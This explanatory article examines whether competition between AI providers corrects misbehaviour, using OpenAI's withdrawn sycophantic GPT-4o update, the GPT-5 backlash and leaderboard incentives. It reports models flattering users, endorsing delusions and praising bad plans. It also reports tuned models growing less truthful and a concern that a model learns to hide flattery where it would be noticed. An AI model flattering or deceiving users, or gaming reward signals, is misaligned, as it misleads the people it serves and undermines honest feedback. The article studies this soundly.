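# Does competition between AI providers correct model misbehavior?

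## How could a rival product keep an AI provider in line?

An AI provider is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to users or businesses, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) or Anthropic (Claude). Their models sometimes misbehave, which means they work against users or other people by flattering them, deceiving them or giving harmful advice. One form of misbehavior is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or of the users' own interests.

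Several providers sell similar assistants, so an unhappy user can switch to another. This could correct misbehavior without a regulator. The provider of a misbehaving model would lose users to a rival whose model behaves better, notice the loss, and fix the model. Economists have long made the same argument about badly run companies, and they have also learned much about when it fails.

### Managers, customers and competitors

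The owners of a large company cannot constantly watch its managers, who may let costs rise or buy other firms for prestige at the owners' expense. Boards and shareholder votes exist partly to prevent this, but a competitor can also discourage it without meaning to. If the badly run firm charges more or makes worse goods, its customers go to the competitor, and the firm shrinks unless the manager improves. Shleifer and Vishny, in *A survey of corporate governance* (1997), described but did not adopt the view that this pressure makes governance reform unnecessary in the long run. Some evidence fits that view. Giroud and Mueller, in *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (2011), found that weakly governed firms had lower stock returns, worse operating performance and lower value, but only in industries with little competition.

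In the AI version, a misbehaving model takes the place of the bad manager, but the analogy is imperfect in an important way. Bad management wastes money, which lets competitors undersell the firm. A provider with a franker model has no automatic advantage in price or appeal over one whose model flatters users, because flattery wastes no money and some customers enjoy it.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond, which he called exit and voice. Exit means switching to a rival or going without the product. Voice means complaining, publicly or to the provider, while remaining a customer. A company can learn from exits that something is wrong but not what, whereas a complaint usually includes a reason. Exit and voice can also interfere with each other. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality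 are the first to move their children from a declining public school to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what had gone wrong.

Customer complaints may matter more where one firm dominates. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that major US airlines received more tweets when flights ran late, especially where the airline operated a large share of the flights in a market. Consumer AI is fairly concentrated too. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), a survey of 1,999 users, found that ChatGPT is the main assistant of 58% of American AI users and Gemini of 25%.

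### How users' reactions get into a model

A chatbot starts as a base model, which the provider pre-trains on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the steps that follow, which together make up post-training:

1. The company trains the model on example answers written by people or by existing models.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes responses to it. Reward signals, which are scores from various sources, rate each response. Training then makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

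The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each one can determine whether the model flatters, even if nobody has asked for flattery. Suppose, using invented scores, that a frank answer gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for being liked, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for three quarters of the total and being liked for one quarter, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70.

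Data on what users like, such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers, are called user signals. Providers can use them as a reward signal during training. Before launch, providers can also collect them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares their behavior, to help decide whether to release the new version. OpenAI used user signals in both ways for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Test users liked the update, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

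A thumbs-up conveys little information. It comes without a reason, and users often give it before they can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. A provider can therefore pay close attention to its users' feedback and still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

### Five conditions

For the threat of losing users to a rival to correct a model, users have to notice the fault, dislike it, find a rival without it, and be able to switch easily. The loss of users then has to matter to the provider, and the provider has to fix the fault. If any of these conditions fails, the threat won't correct the model, though complaints may still work.

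Flattery is hard to notice because it is pleasant and looks like agreement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users had recognized the flattery by its stock phrases of praise. Others tested the model with business ideas they knew to be bad, and it approved them. Still others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and reported criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise, so a rival can help users detect flattery before they switch. But people who post about flattery have already noticed it, so we can't learn from this study what share of all users do. Some practices can't be detected from the conversation at all. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users worried about how companies use their chats, yet roughly 60%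 did not know whether their own assistant trained on them.

Some people who notice flattery don't mind it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some people who detected flattery grew skeptical, while others accepted it or thought it desirable. Noshin and colleagues likewise found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation sought affirmation. Noticing flattery may not even protect users. In the first paper's mathematical model, a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot's strategy can still become more likely to spiral into a delusion. Demand for flattery does seem to have a limit, since participants in an experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not prefer a model more flattering than current ones.

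A better rival has to exist, and the user has to know about it. There may be no better rival, because different providers' models often make the same mistakes (correlated errors). Hirschman described this problem for ordinary goods. If competing products share a defect, unhappy customers switch between firms, and each firm gains as many as it loses. Even if a better rival exists, users may not know about it, because people seem to learn what an assistant is like mostly by using it. Zou found that 41% of people who had heard of Claude but not used it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Some of that gap may be because people who already trust Claude are more likely to start using it.

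Surveys disagree somewhat about switching costs, which are what a customer loses by changing providers, such as stored history, habits or software built around one model. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) called these costs negligible in *Beyond Benchmarks*, after finding that 82% of the active users they surveyed in late 2025 used two or more assistants. But their respondents came largely from technology forums, and the number of assistants a person uses is only indirect evidence of what that person would lose by giving one up. In Zou's survey, which was weighted to represent American AI users, four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Saved conversations, preferences and files also accumulate with one provider and make it harder to leave.

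Businesses face a different obstacle to switching. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points to the prompts, safeguards and automated workflows that a company builds around one model. The company may have to adapt its application even for a rival that does equally well on standard tests. In the paper's economic model, the company therefore gains by switching only if the rival's advantage outweighs the know-how accumulated with the current provider.

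Even if some users leave for a rival, the provider still has to notice and work out why. Companies track engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, commonly by counting daily active users. Someone who takes medical questions to a rival but still opens ChatGPT every day for recipes stays in that count. If the count does fall, there could be many causes, such as a price rise, a competitor's launch or the school holidays.

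### The provider's calculation

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court will enforce them. A firm that secretly sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes a one-time gain and then loses its future sales. A firm therefore stays honest if the future profits it would lose by cheating, discounted to the present, are worth more than that gain.

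For an AI provider, a rough version of the same comparison looks like this. A fault pays if

*g* > *n* × *d* × *V*

where *g* is what the provider gains per user from the fault, *n* is the share of users who notice it, *d* is the share of those who leave (depart) because of it, and *V* is the value of a customer over the time that customer would otherwise have stayed.

In an example with invented numbers, a provider has a million users who each bring in $100. A more flattering model raises use and revenue by 2%, so the provider gains $2 per user, or $2 million. One user in ten notices the flattery, and one in ten of those leaves, so the provider loses 10,000 users and $1 million. The gain is about twice the loss (slightly less, because the users who leave don't bring in the extra $2). To cancel the gain, either the share of users who notice or the share of those who then leave would have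 to roughly double.

A market can have a departure rate of one in ten without being badly broken. If half of the users who notice the flattery dislike it, half of those find a rival without it, and 40% of those bother to switch, then 10% of the users who noticed will leave.

The threat is much stronger in Klein and Leffler's model because they assumed that customers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one buyer has no buyers in the next period. In the example, the firm would risk the whole $100 million, and a 2% gain would not be worth that. They noted that the gain from cheating grows when customers communicate less well, when new, uninformed customers keep arriving, and when people forget. At least the first two conditions seem to apply to chatbots, since conversations are private, no two are alike, and new users keep signing up. Public complaints help because they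 raise *n* and may also deter people who have not yet joined.

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies the same logic to services that buy answers from AI model providers, check them and resell them. Checking costs money and customers can't see it being done. The services check because they could lose future business, and if future business is worth nothing, their effort falls to zero. The effort rises with the share of customers for whom a mistake is expensive, as in law or medicine. But the model assumes that the customer sees every hallucination (a false answer or claim) and always leaves after one, so *n* and *d* both equal one. That assumption is reasonable for a lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief, but it fits flattery badly because the flattered user may never find out.

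In Klein and Leffler's analysis, a firm whose price only just covers its costs always cheats, because it has no future profit to lose. Fierce competition can therefore weaken discipline by reducing *V*, the value of a customer, even while it makes leaving easier. Many AI users also pay nothing. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had any kind of paid plan. When a free user leaves, the provider loses no current subscription revenue, only the chance of some later and whatever it might earn from advertising.

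This calculation can shape the product even if nobody at the company does it. A short A/B test shows extra use right away, but it counts departures only if users leave before the test ends. Users can take months to become disappointed with bad advice, and by then the company may have already chosen the flattering version.

### People who are not customers

A user harmed by a model can leave the provider, but often the person harmed is someone else. If a model helps a landlord write a misleading advertisement, the tenant who believes it has no account to cancel, and the landlord is satisfied and has no reason to leave. In the provider's calculation, *n* × *d* is then close to zero however bad the harm, and a rival whose model refuses the job might lose business.

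Competition among users can make this worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned models to win audiences in settings such as sales, elections and social media. The models became less truthful, even when explicitly told to stick to the truth. The seller or candidate who uses such a model wins sales or votes, while the harm falls on the audience.

Some misbehavior harms both the user and other people. In one post that Noshin and colleagues collected, the writer warned about people who withdraw from their friends because ChatGPT keeps assuring them that they are right. A user who saw a problem could switch to another assistant. The friends can only complain, sue or turn to a regulator, and the number of rival products makes no difference to those options.

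## Why did OpenAI withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update?

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. If the threat of losing users to a rival can correct a flattering model, this episode is a likely place to see it happen. It is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the release, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

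### The version that won the test

OpenAI had released an earlier GPT-4o update, which employees called GG, on March 27. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. Willison (2025) noted that it had just taken second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

That same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these people as delighted rather than complaining. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into the emails.

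For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then compared them in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version that employees came to call HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. That second result mattered because the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and runs ChatGPT.

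HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

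Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, blamed a training and evaluation error, not a plan to hook users. He reported that well-respected people in AI disagreed, believing that the change was intentional and that OpenAI reversed it only because of the reaction. Lambert wrote that for the people who train model behavior at the leading companies, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That claim and the Times's findings can both be true. Trainers need not think about retention if their colleagues then choose among the candidates partly by how many users return.

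### How the flattery got in

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI gave the most detail about one of them, an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Even a signal with a small weight can change which answer wins. In the earlier example, the frank answer had an invented score of 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.75. Suppose OpenAI adds a thumbs signal on which the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.9. If the new signal has one eighth of the weight of the existing total, the two answers tie, and with any more weight the flattering answer wins.

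Small changes also add up. If two changes each shift the scores by 0.03 in favor of flattery, the frank answer stays ahead with either one alone but falls behind with both. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them, and it said that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. It didn't say in either explanation how it weighted the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

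A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would choose. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict these ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to write answers this model predicted people would like. He thought the new reward was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase. He also quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone rating feedback on a stranger's business plan, for example, has no stake in hearing the plan praised.

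OpenAI had used user signals in training before this update. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Some employees had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

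### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests covered areas such as math, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a café plan is not malicious or obviously in danger. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require a sycophancy test before launching a new version.

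The A/B test could not show whether the update was too flattering, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the update partly on those thumbs ratings, so a good score on them mainly confirmed that the training had worked. Only the expert testers were in a position to disagree, but they were relying on a feeling, while many test results were good.

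Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts how Perez and colleagues generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still uses these questions to check whether models side with a user's stated views on philosophy, politics and language technology. OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. Fortune quoted the rule, under which the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

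Anthropic's test might not have stopped HH. It measures whether a model adopts the user's opinions, while HH's most visible fault was gushing over users and their ideas. A model could gush without adopting many of the user's opinions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. He wrote that OpenAI definitely should have had tests for sycophancy, but also asked what they would have shown.

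### From Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release notes, OpenAI mentioned subtle changes that made the model "more proactive". It later admitted that it had disclosed too little in the notes, so users had to discover the other changes themselves.

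One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) collected other cases. A Reddit user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and said was worth a $30,000 investment. ChatGPT also praised a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions for their clarity and self-trust. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned publicly that it is dangerous to tune models to please people at the expense of honesty.

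OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and says that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting expectations. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* records that Altman acknowledged the problem that weekend and promised fixes that same day and in the following week.

OpenAI made its first fix late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A company can edit these instructions in minutes, whereas changing the model itself means retraining it or restoring an old version. Willison published the old and new prompts, which a hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had told the model to "try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about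 vibes was not the cause of the flattery and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

On Monday the teams behind ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong. They concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The same day OpenAI started to restore the older version, GG, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Altman reported that all free users were back on GG and that paying users would soon follow. That night OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The more detailed account followed on Friday, May 2.

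### Complaints, press and departures

The best-supported cause of the withdrawal is complaints from people who kept using ChatGPT, the kind of response Hirschman called voice. The complaints came first, and OpenAI said it had monitored user feedback, among other things, over the weekend and thanked everyone who had spoken up. The complaints also showed what was wrong with the model, which the A/B test's good totals did not. For example, one screenshot showed ChatGPT praising a joke business.

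The users who complained were probably not typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the test users had liked HH and that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. After the rollback, Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that some people had enjoyed the outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming and design. OpenAI seems to have acted on the complaints of a vocal minority, even though its own data on user preferences favored keeping HH.

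Most of the press coverage came too late to explain Sunday's decision. Fortune reported on the affair on Tuesday and CNN (2025) on Friday, both after the rollback had begun. The prospect of bad coverage may still have mattered to OpenAI, and actual coverage may have helped prompt its second explanation. On Wednesday, April 30, Willison called the first explanation relatively thin and mentioned that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI published the second, much fuller explanation two days later.

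There is no public evidence that users left over HH, or that OpenAI withdrew it because it feared they would. OpenAI mentions neither departures nor a rival in its two explanations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no departures either, despite their interviews, and describe the affair as "an embarrassing reputational stumble". OpenAI monitored early usage that weekend but has not said what it saw, so a drop is possible. A drop would have been hard to recognize, because someone who cancels a monthly subscription on a Saturday usually keeps access until the month runs out, and a free user who stays away for two days may be doing so only because it is the weekend.

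OpenAI's data from before the launch showed that people with HH came back more often. ChatGPT also kept growing, from 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback to 800 million later in 2025. That growth could have hidden many departures, but it gave the company little reason to panic about them.

One customer, Lambert, described changing providers because of a model's personality. Two days after OpenAI's second explanation, he wrote that he had moved to Claude the previous summer for that reason, and that OpenAI's recent work on personality had helped bring him back to ChatGPT. This is a single case, and he returned to the company with the flattery problem.

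Rival chatbots did give people something to compare ChatGPT with, and such a comparison can embarrass a provider even if no users switch. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It said there might be a metaphorical sense to explore before it said no. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered "Nah, you're not a god".

Competition may still have played an indirect role. OpenAI cares about its reputation partly because users can switch to a rival, and it could act on that concern without anyone writing it down. But a provider with no rivals would also have had reasons to withdraw HH, because the model broke OpenAI's published rules, embarrassed the company's leaders and endorsed delusions in public. Better evidence for the role of competition would be an employee's statement or a document connecting the rollback to a rival. Such records exist for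 other decisions that OpenAI made later in 2025, so their absence here is weak evidence that competition did not drive the rollback.

### What the rollback left in place

Altman admitted over the weekend that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG, the version OpenAI was about to restore. But in its own explanations, the company described GG's behavior as "more balanced."

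OpenAI did not roll back to a version before GG because GG was better than its predecessors at math, science and coding. Users also could not get GG's coding ability without its flattery, so someone who preferred a franker assistant would have had to give up the whole product.

OpenAI made only a minor fix for the flattery that remained in GG, the restored version. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company adjusted GG's system prompt, and it conceded that system prompts affect a model less than further training does. The next GPT-4o entry in the release notes, from May 12, concerns only image generation. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, also describes the restored version as still sycophantic.

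The system card gives some idea of how much flattery remained after the April rollback. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the test comparison may somewhat favor the newer model. Still, OpenAI was evidently able to reduce sycophancy well below the level the rollback had left. OpenAI published no score for HH, so outsiders can't tell how much the rollback itself reduced sycophancy.

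Users rebelled against HH but put up with GG. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, attributed the uproar to GPT-4o being "really, really bad at being a sycophant", in a comment VentureBeat quoted. Users are less likely to share screenshots of milder flattery and more likely to mistake it for a fair opinion. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Adler said that telling a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic when it will be obvious. If he is right, a provider that responds only to complaints could end up with a model that still flatters users, but too subtly for them to complain.

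The possible harms were more serious than silly business plans. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period and before. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how much chatbots cause such crises, and the cases can't be neatly assigned to GG or HH.

OpenAI kept working on the problem after the rollback. According to the Journal report that Low reposted, the company declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and devoted more resources to understanding and fixing it. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes orange as the middle level of an internal urgency scale that runs from yellow to red.

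OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. The main commitments of May 2 were these:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence is only a tester's judgment.
- Every version goes through a sycophancy test before release.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
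- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first commitment would have stopped HH if someone had been willing to reject it despite its good numbers. None of the four commitments changes the reward signal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI had never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, which is a smaller step than dropping the clicks.

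Within weeks, OpenAI withdrew another update. On June 6 it pulled a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI said it did so because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, the warnings its systems raise about problematic material. Content flags don't measure flattery, but OpenAI cited its own monitoring rather than a public outcry.

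## When has competition pushed a provider towards flattery?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users much less. Customers protested, and within days the company agreed to bring GPT-4o back. Google gained ground on OpenAI that autumn, and OpenAI's leaders responded by raising the alarm internally twice. In October they set a target for more daily users, and in December they told staff to make better use of data on what users like. Measures of usage and of what users like had both favored the flattering update in April.

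### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. OpenAI used examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, and trained GPT-5 not to. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied, but said that GPT-5 also brought other measurable gains.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, and users immediately filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum with complaints. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some had lost a model that their work depended on, and others felt they had lost a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

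Users protested partly because they had lost the freedom to pick a model. Some also suspected that ChatGPT now sent their questions to cheaper models, and some wanted their old usage limits back, so the protest was not simply a demand for flattery. A comparison by Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, is better evidence about personality. Its evaluators compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence, and slightly preferred GPT-4o overall. Surge AI summed up GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional". The evaluators probably had no special attachment to GPT-4o, so it seems to have had a modest appeal beyond its devoted users.

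Altman reversed the removal of GPT-4o just over 24 hours after OpenAI had announced it, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* adds that he restored the model for Plus subscribers, doubled their GPT-5 usage limits and said that usage would help decide how long GPT-4o stayed. The headline suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to cancellations as well as complaints. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that removing the models so suddenly had been a mistake. He did not publicly cite competition from rivals.

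Customers' complaints, which Hirschman calls "voice", led OpenAI to change course, and customers leaving, which he calls "exit", may have helped. But many of these customers wanted the more flattering model, so listening to them meant bringing flattery back. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o only to paying customers, the ones whose departure would immediately reduce its revenue.

OpenAI then adjusted GPT-5 itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often. Tangermann's headline describes this as more sycophancy, whereas OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Both could be right, depending on what the tests counted. A model that opens every reply with "good question" gives unearned praise, but it may still tell someone that a business plan is bad.

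In September, Turley said that OpenAI was testing a system to route sensitive or emotional messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). The system switched models temporarily, one message at a time. A subscriber who returned to GPT-4o could therefore still get a more careful model's answer in the conversations where GPT-4o's warmth mattered most to them.

### A second code orange

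Google's advance began with its image generator, Nano Banana. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted, Nano Banana went viral in August, and the Gemini app briefly displaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. These events don't suggest that people went to Google for a franker or more flattering assistant.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. OpenAI had used the same level of alarm in the spring to deal with sycophancy, but this time it was about growth. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

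This message is much better evidence of competitive pressure than anything from the April rollback. In it, the head of the product named that pressure, complained about the reception of the safer model and pointed staff to a growth target. Still, the target did not require flattery. OpenAI could have won more daily users with a faster chatbot or a better image generator, and a model can fail to connect with users because it is curt or dull. But the target gave staff a reason to prefer whichever version brought people back, and in April that had been HH.

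OpenAI also made ChatGPT safer that month, updating GPT-5 on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. By mid-October Altman had announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax other limits. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly", and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations.

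These two efforts could proceed at the same time because they concerned mostly different conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that is many people, but a fix aimed at them could leave unchanged how the model responds to everyone else's café plans and essays.

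A friendly personality need not be sycophantic. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI said that all of them met its internal standard on sycophancy. If that holds for later presets, a provider can compete on warmth without giving up honesty. This is harder when the provider uses users' immediate reactions to improve warmth, because users reward undeserved compliments as well as a kind tone.

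### The memo after Gemini 3

In November Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. About two weeks later, in early December, Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI's highest level of alarm. Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) recall that only a year earlier ChatGPT was growing so fast that OpenAI complained of struggling to find enough computing power.

The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo. Its article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reports that Altman wanted staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He told them to improve it through "better use of user signals". According to the full article, which Low reposted, Altman linked this to the rivalry. He called improving the models in this way the company's top priority and said,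 as an example, that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

Altman gave up some revenue for this. Fortune (2025) lists OpenAI's advertising plans among the projects he delayed, and quotes him calling it "a critical time for ChatGPT". He had financial reasons to worry about growth. OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to data centers and other infrastructure, and the Journal's reporters thought the company might not be able to pay for its computing contracts if competitors kept taking its market share.

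The code red was less unusual than press coverage made it seem. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared them before when it wanted everyone to focus on one goal. The instruction about user signals matters more, because OpenAI's reliance on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

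In the passages that the Journal quoted, Altman did not ask for a more flattering model. Tangermann goes beyond Altman's words in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reading the memo as doubling down on user feedback even if that meant more sycophancy. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now have its benefits. Whether he was right depends on how well a company can separate those benefits from the worst effects.

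### Why votes between two answers can reward flattery

Anyone can vote on LM Arena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site combines the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale like the one used for chess players. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

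*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. A lead of 35 points gives about 55%.

Suppose two equally good models split the votes evenly, and then one developer tunes its model to compliment users. If one voter in ten always picks the more flattering answer and the rest still split evenly, the tuned model wins 10% + 45% = 55% of the votes. That gives it a lead of about 35 rating points, though it answers no question better than before. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that flattery can raise a model's leaderboard score even if most voters are indifferent to it.

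OpenAI trained GPT-4o on similar votes, which it collected from ChatGPT users choosing between two answers. People who worked on the training told the Journal that the company called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". If users choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score flattery slightly higher. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, that small difference may lead the chatbot to flatter users in far more than 55% of its answers. One person who had worked on the model described the process as teaching a model to copy users' preferences and then maximizing the score.

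A model trained like this should also do well on LM Arena, where voters make the same kind of judgment. They compare two answers to a question they have just asked and vote before acting on either. OpenAI's internal "win rate" came from similar comparisons, so neither the leaderboard nor the company's own tests measured how well an answer worked once someone acted on it.

GPT-4o followed this pattern. Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities like science and reasoning. OpenAI then put an anonymous version on LM Arena, where it did far better than the company expected. When GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, it topped the leaderboard with record scores. It also greatly increased daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, as opposed to a small but statistically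 significant one.

This doesn't prove that flattery produced the votes. People who vote on LM Arena can reward correct answers when they recognize them, but they can also reward clearer writing or a better sense of what the user wanted, which tests of science and reasoning can't detect. A good, frank model can rank high, and nothing in the Journal's account suggests that Gemini 3 reached its position by flattering anyone. But a company in a hurry to climb the leaderboard can make its model either more intelligent or more flattering, and flattery is easier to add.

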